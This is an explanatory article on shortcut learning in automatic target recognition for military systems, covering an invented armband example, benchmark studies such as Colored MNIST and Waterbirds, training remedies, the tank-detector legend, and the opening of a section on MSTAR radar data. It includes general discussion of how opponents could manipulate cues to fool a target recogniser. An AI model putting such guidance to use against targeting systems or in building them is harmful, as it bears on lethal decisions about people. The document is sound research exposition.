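# Misleading cues in military target recognition: training data, misidentification and adversarial testing

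## How a target recogniser comes to depend on one cue

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to target classes, such as tank, lorry or armed person. Armed forces want it to assist human operators and for use in partly autonomous systems. Current ATR systems learn from examples: people collect images and label what each one contains, and a training algorithm adjusts a neural network until its outputs match the labels. Developers don't specify which features define a tank, so the network uses whatever separates the classes in the training images. This may be the outline of the vehicle, but it may also be the ground under it, the angle of the camera or a strip of coloured cloth on a sleeve.

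A cue is any feature of the input that a recogniser can use to tell classes apart. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the class in the training data but is no part of what makes the object a target. The term "shortcut learning" goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which argues that many odd failures of neural networks are instances of the same problem. For example, a network classifies cows well on grass but fails when they stand on a beach, because it relied heavily on the grass. A classifier that seemed to find pneumonia in X-rays had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. The paper lists "tank legend" among the older names for the problem, after a much-repeated story about a tank detector.

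### From sensor to target report

*Definitions and Performance Measures*, the opening chapter of Bruce Schachter's textbook on ATR, describes the classic design. A sensor delivers an image, using an ordinary camera, an infrared camera or a synthetic aperture radar (SAR). SAR builds an image from echoes gathered along the sensor's path, and works by day or night and through cloud. A prescreener then selects anything that stands out from its surroundings, and a classifier discards the clutter and assigns a class to each remaining object. The system produces a target report with a location, one or more class labels and a probability estimate for each label, such as "tank, 0.8". Operators usually set a threshold and see only detections that score above it. A lower threshold catches more real targets but raises more false alarms.

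Many newer detectors merge the two stages into one network. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of these models. Nearly all had first been trained on a public collection of 328,000 everyday photographs. On 3,316 frames of military footage, the best approached an average precision of 30% (a score that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right). They concluded that training on military data is still crucial.

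Military data are expensive to collect. Flight hours, foreign vehicle rental and drivers are, according to the textbook chapter, often the largest development cost. Radar adds to the expense because a vehicle's radar image changes so much with viewing direction that, according to *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025), training needs thousands of labelled images at finely spaced angles. Collections therefore tend to come from a few sites on a few occasions, and recording conditions are correlated. In the footage that Liezenga and colleagues used, every aerial video came from a site in France and every ground-level video from Norway. They used it only for testing, so no network could learn to rely on this pattern. But if one vehicle type had appeared only in Norway, a network trained on that footage could have identified it by the scenery.

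A target recogniser's reliance on one cue is a matter of training coverage, meaning the range of targets, non-targets, settings, angles and markings in the training data, and the range of their combinations. A dataset can include snow scenes and every type of tank but have no examples of one type of tank in snow.

During training, the network outputs a probability for each class, and a formula called the loss turns this output into a penalty. The usual formula is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so the penalty is 0.02 when that probability is 0.98 and 3.9 when it is 0.02. The penalty depends only on the probability, regardless of which features of the image produced it. The training algorithm slightly adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the average penalty over all images, and repeats this many thousands of times.

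### The red armband

An invented example shows where this leads. Suppose a training set holds 5,000 images of fighters and 5,000 of other people. Of the fighters 95% wear a red armband, and 2% of the others happen to wear red. Two rules are available. One says that red means fighter. The other goes by weapons and equipment, and it is right 85% of the time in every group, since rifles are often hidden and tools can look like rifles. (The difficulty is real even if the number is not: the textbook chapter mentions a programme in which the recogniser had to tell people with large weapons from people with lumber or farm tools.)

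| Group | Training images | Colour rule correct | Equipment rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter with red | 4,750 | 100% | 85% |
| Fighter without red | 250 | 0% | 85% |
| Other person with red | 100 | 0% | 85% |
| Other person without red | 4,900 | 100% | 85% |
| All | 10,000 | 96.5% | 85% |

The colour rule is 11.5 points more accurate overall. A network that used only colour, with well-chosen probabilities, would also have a lower average loss, about 0.15 compared with about 0.42 for one that used only equipment. Yet the colour rule is wrong on every image in two of the four groups. This barely affects the average because those groups hold only 350 of the 10,000 images. Worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of class and cue where the system does worst, is 0% for the colour rule and 85% for the equipment rule.

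Even a network that combined both cues in the statistically best way would not be safe, because it would give the same answer as colour alone on all 10,000 images. Equipment would change only its confidence. In these data an armband is 47.5 times as common among fighters as among others (95% against 2%), while visible equipment is only 5.7 times as common (85% against 15%). The network would therefore classify a person with an armband and no equipment as a fighter, at odds of about 8 to 1, and a person with equipment and no armband as a non-fighter, at about 3.5 to 1.

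In this example, the system then goes into the field, where there are 100 fighters and 900 other people. In one case, the armband pattern still holds. In the other, only 10% of fighters still wear red, compared with 20% of the other people.

| Rule and situation | People flagged | Fighters among them | Precision | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, pattern holds | 113 | 95 | 84% | 97.7% |
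| Colour, pattern broken | 190 | 10 | 5% | 73% |
| Equipment, either situation | 220 | 85 | 39% | 85% |

Precision is the share of flagged objects that are targets. After the pattern breaks, the colour rule flags 190 people, of whom 180 are not fighters, so its precision is about 5%. Its overall accuracy is still 73%, but accuracy is a poor guide here because a system that flagged nobody would score 90%.

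While the pattern holds, the colour rule in the table is much more precise than the equipment rule (84% against 39%), so a developer could reasonably have chosen it on that evidence. The equipment rule uses the "right" cue but still flags 135 people who are not fighters. Because there are nine non-fighters for every fighter, an error rate of 15% produces more false alarms than hits. The same imbalance lowers the colour rule's precision from 98% on the training set, where the classes are equal in size, to 84% in the field, even when armbands still match the training pattern.

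Calibration is the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. A colour-based network would learn to label every person in red a fighter with a confidence of about 0.98, since 4,750 of the 4,850 people in red in its training data were fighters. In the field, it would be correct for about 84% of people in red if the pattern holds and about 5% if the pattern breaks, but its stated confidence would be 0.98 in both cases. The equipment rule is also miscalibrated (0.85 stated, 39% correct), but anyone who knows that one person in ten is a fighter can correct it with simple arithmetic. Correcting the colour rule would require knowing who is currently wearing red. *Definitions and Performance Measures* warns that ATR scores often assume equally common classes and representative training data. It adds that when the data are not representative, it is unclear what to expect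 of the system.

### Why the easy cue comes first

In the armband example, colour is the better predictor, so any method that minimises average error will use it. Experiments suggest that a network may rely on the easier cue even when that cue predicts less well.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the class, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. The study generated data with two cues, held the intended one at 90% predictivity, and made the other less predictive but stronger in the signal. When the second cue was strong enough, networks relied on it instead of the more predictive one. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, an 18-layer image network likewise favoured the circle when it took up more of the image,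 even where the square's colour predicted the class better. A target recogniser may come to depend on the ground around a vehicle for the same reason, since the ground usually fills more of the image than the vehicle does. An armband is small, but it is presumably still more available than a rifle, because a patch of saturated red takes very little processing to find, whereas a rifle has to be recognised by shape.

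How common a cue is also matters. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, worked this out for simplified networks whose training can be followed with pen and paper. One can split what the network has to learn into separate patterns, and the error that remains on pattern $i$ after training time $t$ is

$$\text{error}_i(t) = e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}\,\text{error}_i(0),$$

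where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ is the strength of the pattern in the data. Patterns that a large share of the examples have in common get a larger $\lambda_i$, so the network learns them first.

More training does not fully undo the head start. For a linear network, and groups of examples that share no features, Lim and colleagues derived the weight that a group's pattern keeps once training is over:

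$$w = \frac{\pi m}{\sigma^2 + \pi m^2}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the group's share of the data, $m$ measures how distinct the group is and $\sigma^2$ measures how much its members vary. In the armband example, with $m$ and $\sigma^2$ both set to 1 for convenience, fighters with armbands are 47.5% of the data and get a weight of 0.32. Fighters without armbands are 2.5% and get 0.024, about a thirteenth as much. The two weights would be nearly equal if the members of each group hardly varied ($\sigma^2 = 0.001$), but photographs of people in the field vary a great deal. Armband images would not satisfy the formula's assumptions, so the factor of thirteen is only an illustration. However, the paper reports the same tendencies in an ordinary image network, on picture sets including ones where 95% of examples follow the shortcut.

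Researchers disagree about why models come to prefer shortcuts. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) trained a linear model on data that contained both a shortcut and a perfect, stable cue. After 50,000 passes through the data, the training loss was almost zero, but the model did no better than chance on test data. It had used the shortcut for most training examples and memorised the exceptions. The paper attributes this to ordinary training's bias towards the widest possible margin between classes. Lim and colleagues find that the preference for shortcuts can persist even when the margin is controlled, and Hermann and colleagues found linear models relatively free of this preference in their own set-up. The disagreement matters when choosing among remedies that change the training weights. All three groups agree that a low training loss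 is no evidence that the network has learned the intended cue.

### Why a held-out test cannot expose the shortcut

The standard check on a trained network is a held-out test, which uses examples set aside from the same collection as the training data. This test detects a network that has merely memorised its training images, but not one that relies on the armband. If 2,000 of the 10,000 images are set aside at random, they will contain roughly 950 fighters with red, 50 without, 20 other people with red and 980 without, so the colour rule will again score about 96.5%.

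In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. It easily classified new images of the same kind. When they moved the shapes to other positions, accuracy fell to random guessing, because the network had learned location. The network could have passed the first test by using shape, location or the number of white pixels, since moons were smaller, and no amount of testing on the same kind of image could have shown which it used.

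Relying on a shortcut can raise a model's score on a held-out test if the test images contain the same cue. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed a standard photograph collection with 22 different JPEG settings and linked each class of object to one setting, weakly in some versions and strongly in others. As the link got stronger, accuracy rose on test images with the same link, but strong links lowered accuracy on the original test images. People can hardly see compression traces, so looking through the pictures would not have revealed the problem. An ATR collection in which images of enemy vehicles came from one kind of camera and images of friendly vehicles from another could contain a similar cue without anyone noticing.

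D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish two situations that can lie behind the same good score. In a structural failure, a predictor has to use the misleading cue to get the best held-out score. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The armband case is also a structural failure, since no other cue in the invented data scores higher than colour. In an underspecified problem, several rules reach the same score, so the held-out test does not distinguish them. If equipment also gave 96.5%, which cue the network used might depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers that start training. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in that starting point and found that they behaved differently on tests outside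 the training conditions.

Scoring the groups separately, as in the armband table, does help, but someone has to suspect armbands first and then label every test image for them. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the best-known training method built on worst-group error has the same drawback. A background-only control needs fewer labels but works only for cues outside the target. The tester removes the target from the image and measures how much accuracy remains. If most of it remains, the network has been relying on the surroundings.

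### Missing conditions, stale cues and manipulated cues

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it processes in use. Distinguishing between kinds of shift is useful in target recognition because the failures they cause need different tests.

**A missing condition** is a coverage gap in which the training data lack, or barely contain, a condition or combination of conditions that occurs in use. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 24 images of each of 15 military vehicle types, none of them camouflaged. The detectors did substantially worse on 303 real photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or special multi-spectral covers. The authors attribute this partly to visual shortcuts, but camouflage also hides the barrel and the tracks, which would make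 recognition harder for a human observer too. How much of the loss better training can recover helps to separate the two explanations, at least roughly. Adding artificially camouflaged pictures to the training set raised mean average precision by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting, so a good part of the loss probably came from the coverage gap rather than from hidden features.

Radar recognisers have a similar problem. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) reports that networks trained under standard conditions often perform worse when the viewing angle, the target's configuration or the sensor settings change.

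The recogniser may not indicate that an object is unfamiliar. Its class probabilities must add up to 1, so it still divides them among the classes it knows, sometimes giving a very high probability to one of them. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that label an abstract pattern "guitar" with high certainty. Test rules can also exclude a coverage gap from the score. *Definitions and Performance Measures* notes that a test may exempt certain missed targets from penalty, including objects under camouflage netting.

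**A stale cue** is one that no longer indicates what it did in the training data. The armband case with 10% and 20% is an example. The training data contained every sort of person in that field, including fighters without red and civilians with it, but the proportions have since changed, perhaps because the fighters have new uniforms or shops have started selling red jackets. Collecting another 10,000 images from the old period would not help, because they would repeat the old proportions. But the existing data were enough to predict the failure, because the group table already had zeros in it before deployment. When a condition is missing from the data, there is no group to score, and someone has to collect images of it.

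**A manipulated cue** can produce the same numbers. Fighters who work out what the system responds to can take their armbands off or get other people to wear red. The difference is that an opponent chooses the change, can choose it after watching the system work, and has no reason to stop at 10% and 20%. If no fighter wears red and everyone else does, the colour rule flags all 900 non-fighters, misses all 100 fighters and has an accuracy of zero. Fighters can also manipulate equipment cues, for example by hiding a rifle under a coat, but going without a usable weapon is a greater disadvantage to them than going without an armband. That disadvantage is a reason to prefer one cue to another, and accuracy figures don't measure it.

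A test on a fair sample of field conditions measures how well the system performs on average when the opponent isn't trying to fool it. To find out how well it withstands deliberate deception, an adversarial test is needed, in which people or software search for inputs that the system gets wrong. The result depends on how inventive the testers were and how long they had, so even if the system passes, a new opponent may find something they missed.

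## Colour as the cue: controlled experiments and training remedies

The armband figures are invented, but researchers have built image collections with the same structure and trained real networks on them. They add the cue themselves, so they know how often it misleads and can measure how much a network relies on it. The two best-known collections contain images of digits and birds, and their results apply to military imagery only by analogy.

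### Digits in red and green

MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) coloured these images to make Colored MNIST, in which a network has to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). They first flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even someone who read every digit correctly would agree with the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured images green if labelled low and red if labelled high, but swapped the colours for 20% of the images in one training set, 10% in another and 90% in the test set. Red therefore usually went with the label "high" in training and "low" in the test.

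A classifier that uses only colour is therefore right 85% of the time across the two training sets but 10% of the time in the test set, while one that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in all three. As with the armband, the misleading cue is more accurate until the pattern changes.

| Training method | Accuracy, training sets | Accuracy, test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
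| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible result from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

The ordinary network did far worse than chance once the colours switched. It scored 17.1%, whereas colour alone would have given 10%, so it must have made some use of shape. It probably also memorised some training images, because it got 87.4% right in training, while the best combination of the two cues gets only 85%, since it follows colour whenever they disagree. The greyscale network could not use colour, and its accuracy hardly changed between training and test. Invariant risk minimisation, which is explained below, came within about six points of the greyscale network.

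Such a complete reversal is more like a manipulated cue than a stale one.

### Birds on the wrong background

In the Waterbirds dataset, the shortcut is the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or land. The network must distinguish waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. The test set splits each kind evenly between the two backgrounds so that it has enough images to measure accuracy on the rare groups.

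Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 97.3% (with the groups weighted as in the training set) and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The network had classified every training image correctly, including the rare ones. A search over training settings raised the worst-group accuracy only to 63.7%.

### Balancing the groups

The most direct remedy is to collect the missing combinations. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used ordinary training on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of matching backgrounds. When every background matched, so that no waterbird appeared on land, worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. It rose to 73.8% at 95% matching and 91.9% with an even split. The best of the special training methods below reach about the same accuracy as the even split.

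In the armband example, fully balancing the data would take 4,500 more images of fighters without red and 4,800 more of other people with red. Adding only 1,000 of each would lower the colour rule's overall accuracy to 80.4%, below the equipment rule's 85%. Stopping there would be unwise, though, because Hermann and colleagues found that networks can rely on an easy cue even when a harder one predicts better.

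A developer who can't collect more images can balance the groups by discarding some. Keeping 56 images from each Waterbirds group leaves only 224, yet in Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison this kind of subsampling reached 89.1% accuracy in the worst group. The networks had already learned from ImageNet, a large public photograph collection. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, likewise found that simple balancing matched much more complicated methods.

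Reweighting keeps all the images but counts some more than others. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss on group $g$ for a network with internal weights $\theta$, $n_g$ the number of images in the group, $n$ the total number of images and $m$ the number of groups. Training can then minimise any of these:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta)}_{\text{average loss}} \qquad\quad \underbrace{\sum_{g} \frac{1}{m}\, L_g(\theta)}_{\text{equal group weights}} \qquad\quad \underbrace{\max_{g}\, L_g(\theta)}_{\text{worst-group loss}}$$

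Ordinary training uses the average loss, in which each group counts in proportion to its size. If the four armband groups count equally instead, the colour rule's accuracy falls from 96.5% to 50%, while the equipment rule's stays at 85%. Red armbands then account for half the weight among fighters and half among other people, so colour no longer helps to predict the class. Training now favours equipment, which gives a loss of 0.42, because a network that used only colour could do no better than a loss of 0.69, by predicting 0.5 every time.

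The drawback is that each of the 100 images of other people in red counts 49 times as much as one of the 4,900 without red. If 30 of those 100 happen to show the same street, the street becomes a strong cue too. It is also easier for a large network to classify by colour and memorise the 350 exceptions than to learn the equipment rule. A network that did this would score 100% on all four training groups, whatever their weights, and outperform the equipment rule on them. It would still get the two rare groups wrong on new images.

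### Minimising the worst group's loss

Some groups may be harder to learn than others even when all count equally, and fixed weights don't adjust for this. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the worst-group loss. It gives each group a weight and, at each step, raises the weights of groups with a high loss, rescales all the weights to add up to 1, and uses them to update the network. Training therefore concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss. In the armband data, a network that minimised average loss using only colour would have a worst-group loss of 3.9, for other people in red. One that used only equipment would have a worst-group loss of 0.42.

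Group DRO also fails when the network memorises its training images. Sagawa and colleagues found that, with the usual settings, it fitted every Waterbirds training image but reached only 76.9% accuracy on the worst test group. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to identify hair colour and the shortcut is gender, it did no better than ordinary training (41.1% for both). Once a network has almost no loss on any training image, the worst group's loss is also almost zero, so the method has nothing left to correct.

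Regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training images perfectly, made the difference. A strong penalty on large internal weights raised group DRO to 84.6% on Waterbirds. The same penalty lowered ordinary training to 21.3%, because a network that can't fit every image and is trained to minimise average loss fits the small groups poorly. Stopping after a single pass through the data had a similar effect, with 86.0% for group DRO and 6.7% for ordinary training.

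Even then, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group, but by only 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant the developer tunes, so that training gave small groups more weight. With the strong penalty, this change raised accuracy on the worst group from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

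### Retraining only the last layer

An image network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer weighs them to choose a class. Kirichenko and colleagues suspected that the trouble lies mostly in this weighting. They took networks trained on ordinary Waterbirds and tested them on birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. Even networks trained without any mismatched backgrounds reached 94%. The networks had already learned features for the birds but gave the background too much weight.

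The remedy is therefore to train a network in the ordinary way on all the data, then replace its last layer with one fitted on a small set in which all groups are the same size, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. This set should preferably contain images that were not in the training set. Refitting takes minutes on one graphics processor. For the armband, 100 held-out images from each of the four groups might be a reasonable start.

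| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, after tuning | 97.0% | 63.7% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Equal group weights | 95.1% | 88.0% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Worst-group loss (group DRO) | 93.5% | 91.4% | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Ordinary | 98.1% | 74.9% | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| Last layer retrained on balanced images | 94.2% | 92.9% | Kirichenko and colleagues |

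The two research groups got quite different results from ordinary training (63.7% and 74.9%), so each remedy is best compared with the same group's baseline. All the remedies lowered average accuracy by a few points, as expected when a network stops using a cue that is right 95% of the time.

Retraining the last layer can only work if the network has already learned the right features. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues joined a picture of a car or truck to a handwritten 0 or 1, this time using a network with no prior training on photographs. When the digit always indicated the vehicle, a new last layer could not reliably recover the vehicle from the network's features. When 1% of the training images were exceptions, it could. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, add that networks sometimes lose important attributes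 before the last layer, and that retraining on features from all layers improved results significantly. So including a few fighters without armbands in the original training data may help out of proportion to their number, especially if rifles are hard to make out.

### Penalising cues that vary between places

Invariant risk minimisation needs a different kind of information. Nobody has to label colours, but someone has to record which set each image came from. In Colored MNIST, colour is right 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other. A network that relies on colour can't state a confidence that is correct in both. Shape is right 75% of the time in both, so a confidence of 0.75 fits everywhere. The method penalises this kind of mismatch by minimising

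$$\sum_{e} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big),$$

where $R^e(\Phi)$ is the average loss of the network $\Phi$ on training set $e$ and $w$ is a number that multiplies the network's output. The gradient measures how much the loss on that set would change if someone scaled the outputs slightly up or down. It is zero when the outputs are already at the right strength for that set. The constant $\lambda$ controls how much this counts.

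For the armband, a developer would need, for example, one collection in which 95% of fighters wear red and another in which 70% do. If armbands were equally common in both, the penalty would not detect the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues also point out that developers normally shuffle data from different sources together, which destroys the information the method needs.

The results have not held up well. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the original paper, trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image collections (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). Under the same rules for choosing settings, no method beat well-tuned ordinary training by more than one point on average. On the reversed colours of Colored MNIST, ordinary training scored 10.0% and the invariant method 10.1%.

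The choice of settings explains the difference from the original 66.9%. Every method has settings such as $\lambda$, and the natural way to choose them is by their accuracy on held-out images from the training sets. Colour still predicts the label in those images, so this procedure picks a network that relies on colour. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used images from the reversed test set to choose the settings, the invariant method reached 65.2% and ordinary training 30.0%. The invariant method can evidently work, but only for a developer who already has images from the new conditions.

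Their finding is sometimes a reason to dismiss all such remedies, and I think that would go too far.

In their comparison, group DRO was given only the collection each image came from, whereas in the Waterbirds experiments it was given the combination of bird and background. In most of the seven collections, the style or setting of the pictures changed, but no cue switched its meaning. The comparison is strong evidence that methods given only the source of each image are unlikely to help much. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) also supports this conclusion. On another coloured version of MNIST, the invariant method did no better than ordinary training, while greyscale "worked perfectly".

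### Removing or randomising colour

Greyscale, the simplest remedy, did best on the reversed colours. A milder version changes the colours of training images at random, so that they no longer predict the class. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe such alterations as "feature removal", because the more a developer varies a feature in training, the less the network's answer depends on it. This helps only if the developer varies the misleading feature.

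Converting images to greyscale would help less with the armband than with the digits, because a network can still detect a grey band on a sleeve. The developer would have to paint armbands out or add them at random to both fighters and other people, and would need to know about the armbands first.

Removing colour also removes useful information. In Colored MNIST, it lowers the best achievable accuracy from 85% to 75% while the training pattern holds. In the armband example, precision in the field would fall from 84% to 39% if the pattern still held. Some colours also matter for reasons other than accuracy. A recogniser given only greyscale images can't tell a red cross from a black one, and the red cross is a protective emblem, which marks people and objects protected by the law of war.

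### Shortcuts that nobody has labelled

Most of these remedies, like scoring the groups separately, need labels for a cue that someone already suspects. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares several correction methods, and all but one need such labels.

One way around this is to let a first network find the exceptions. The developer trains it normally, assumes the images it gets wrong are those where the shortcut fails, and gives them more weight when training a second network. In the armband data, a colour-based network would get exactly the 350 exceptions wrong. A method of this kind reached 86.7% accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group in the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, although it still used group labels to choose its settings. *SAGE* (2026) lists 88.7% for a method that used no group labels at all, about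 four points below last-layer retraining. However, the two-network approach can also give extra weight to mislabelled images, up to 200 of them if 2% of the 10,000 armband labels were wrong.

A rough guess at the cue may be enough for the remedy to help. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment without gender labels. They used lipstick as a stand-in and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they used the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

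Several shortcuts at once are harder to deal with than one. The reproducibility study considers only one at a time, though it acknowledges that more can be active. Lim and colleagues developed a measure of how easily a network picks up a cue. When they tested it on Waterbirds with more than one shortcut, they found that it could miss the one the network learned later. If a developer removes the armband cue, the network may then rely on boots or vehicles instead.

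Large pretrained vision models can still rely on misleading cues such as the background. One of them, CLIP, learned from a huge number of captioned pictures and can classify images without further training. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) split CLIP's internal description of an image into 50 concepts, and removing the ones for background improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) found that three models with the same architecture but different training differed in how strongly they relied on regions outside the object.

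The most encouraging result is for training data in which some combinations of object and background never appear. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a way of making CLIP's features insensitive to background, and reports nearly the same robustness whether 95% or 100% of the training backgrounds match. In the earlier experiment with ordinary training, going from 95% to 100% led to a 35-point drop. The paper also reports gains in telling pairs of vehicle types apart in everyday photographs, a task closer to target recognition than classifying birds. It is unclear whether the method would work on infrared or radar images, since CLIP learned from ordinary pictures.

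Errors attributed to background may have other causes. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) re-examined a benchmark on which CLIP's errors had seemed to come mainly from unusual surroundings, and traced them to viewpoint, the object's size in the image and confusion between similar species, which removing the background cue would not have fixed.

Progress on Waterbirds has nearly stopped for shortcuts with labels. Worst-group accuracy was 91.4% in 2019 and 92.9% in 2022, and *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports 91.2% for its own method. Little room for improvement remains, because a network trained and tested on birds without any background gets 95.5%. When whole groups were missing from the training data, the 2025 method's worst-group accuracy was only 59.6%, which was still better than the methods it was compared with. New methods are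 still being tested on the same datasets. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), for example, uses both Colored MNIST and Waterbirds. Because researchers already know the shortcut in Waterbirds, a good score there is weak evidence that a method will find an unknown one.

### Designing the dataset

These experiments suggest planning a collection around combinations of class and cue rather than the total number of images. Training on the 224 balanced bird images gave better results for the worst group than ordinary training on all 4,795. Recording the site, date, sensor and visible markings for every image is also useful, because reweighting and invariant training depend on such records, which are hard to reconstruct later.

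Collecting enough images for every combination of class and cues soon becomes impractical as cues are added. Two classes and five yes-or-no cues make 64 groups, which average about 156 images each in a collection of 10,000. Ten cues make 2,048 groups, with an average of fewer than five images each. In a staged collection, the organisers can instead break the links between cues and classes by drawing lots for who wears an armband, which vehicle goes to which site and which camera films it. This protects even against cues that nobody has thought of, such as a particular camera's compression traces, as long as they come from the site or the equipment and not from the target itself. Wartime footage can't be randomised in this way, so the developer has to fall back on labels and reweighting.

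Some of the balanced images should go into the test set. Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than during training. Sagawa and colleagues warn that their tuning was easier because their validation images were more balanced than those a developer would normally have. If a random armband test set included only about 20 other people in red, an accuracy of 85% on them would have a margin of error of about 16 points either way. With 400 such images, the margin would be 3.5 points.

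## Radar images of vehicles: networks that recognise the background

### The tank detector that learned the weather

The name "tank legend" comes from a story about the US Army. In the usual version, researchers train a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. They take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, train on half of each set, and find that the network classifies the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tries it on new photographs, and it does no better than chance. Eventually someone notices that the network has learned to recognise the weather, because the photographer took all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days.

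The story illustrates well why a held-out test can't expose a shortcut, but there is no good evidence that it happened. The writer Gwern collected many versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, and they differ in almost every detail. The events take place in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War. The cue is cloud, shadow, the time of day or the way a laboratory developed the film, and in some versions the tanks are in sunshine. No version cites an original report. The references tend to lead back to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who told the story in print in 1992. Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), points out that Dreyfus called it a "legend" in an article that year but dropped the word in a book the same year.

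The most likely origin of the story is a question from the audience at a conference. In a 2013 email, which Gwern reproduces, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote that the story came from him. About fifty years earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles on a network that could detect tanks in a picture. He stood up and said that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. Fredkin was writing from memory, and he didn't claim that anyone had checked whether he was right.

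In 1962–63, Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford did build a layered classifier to find tanks in aerial photographs, and they published a paper on it in 1964. Kanal later recalled that the classifier worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Gwern suspects that this was the work Fredkin heard about, which is plausible but unproven. If so, the weather explanation was probably wrong, because the researchers' image processing removed absolute brightness. The project, the paper and Fredkin's recollection are documented, but the failed Pentagon test is not.

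Gwern also argues that the story exaggerates the danger. Developers now routinely standardise the brightness of images, vary it at random during training and start from networks already trained on large photograph collections. If biased datasets often ruined deployed systems, people would presumably cite those systems instead of a fiction. There are some real cases, though, including one from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who hired students to photograph 54 classes of insects in vials of alcohol. The students worked through one box, and so one class, at a time, and different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a map of the image regions it relied on showed that it was using the bubbles to tell the classes apart.

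Something similar happened with the standard collection of radar images for target recognition, and there researchers have measured the effect.

### Ten vehicles on grass

The collection is called MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). The US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, produced it in the 1990s. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of all studies of SAR target recognition still rely on it. The public images show ten types of vehicle, including two tanks, several armoured personnel carriers, a lorry and a bulldozer.

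In the standard test, a network trains on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17° and then classifies 3,203 taken at 15°. The depression angle is the angle between the horizontal and the radar's line of sight down to the target. Modern networks classify about 99% of the test images correctly.

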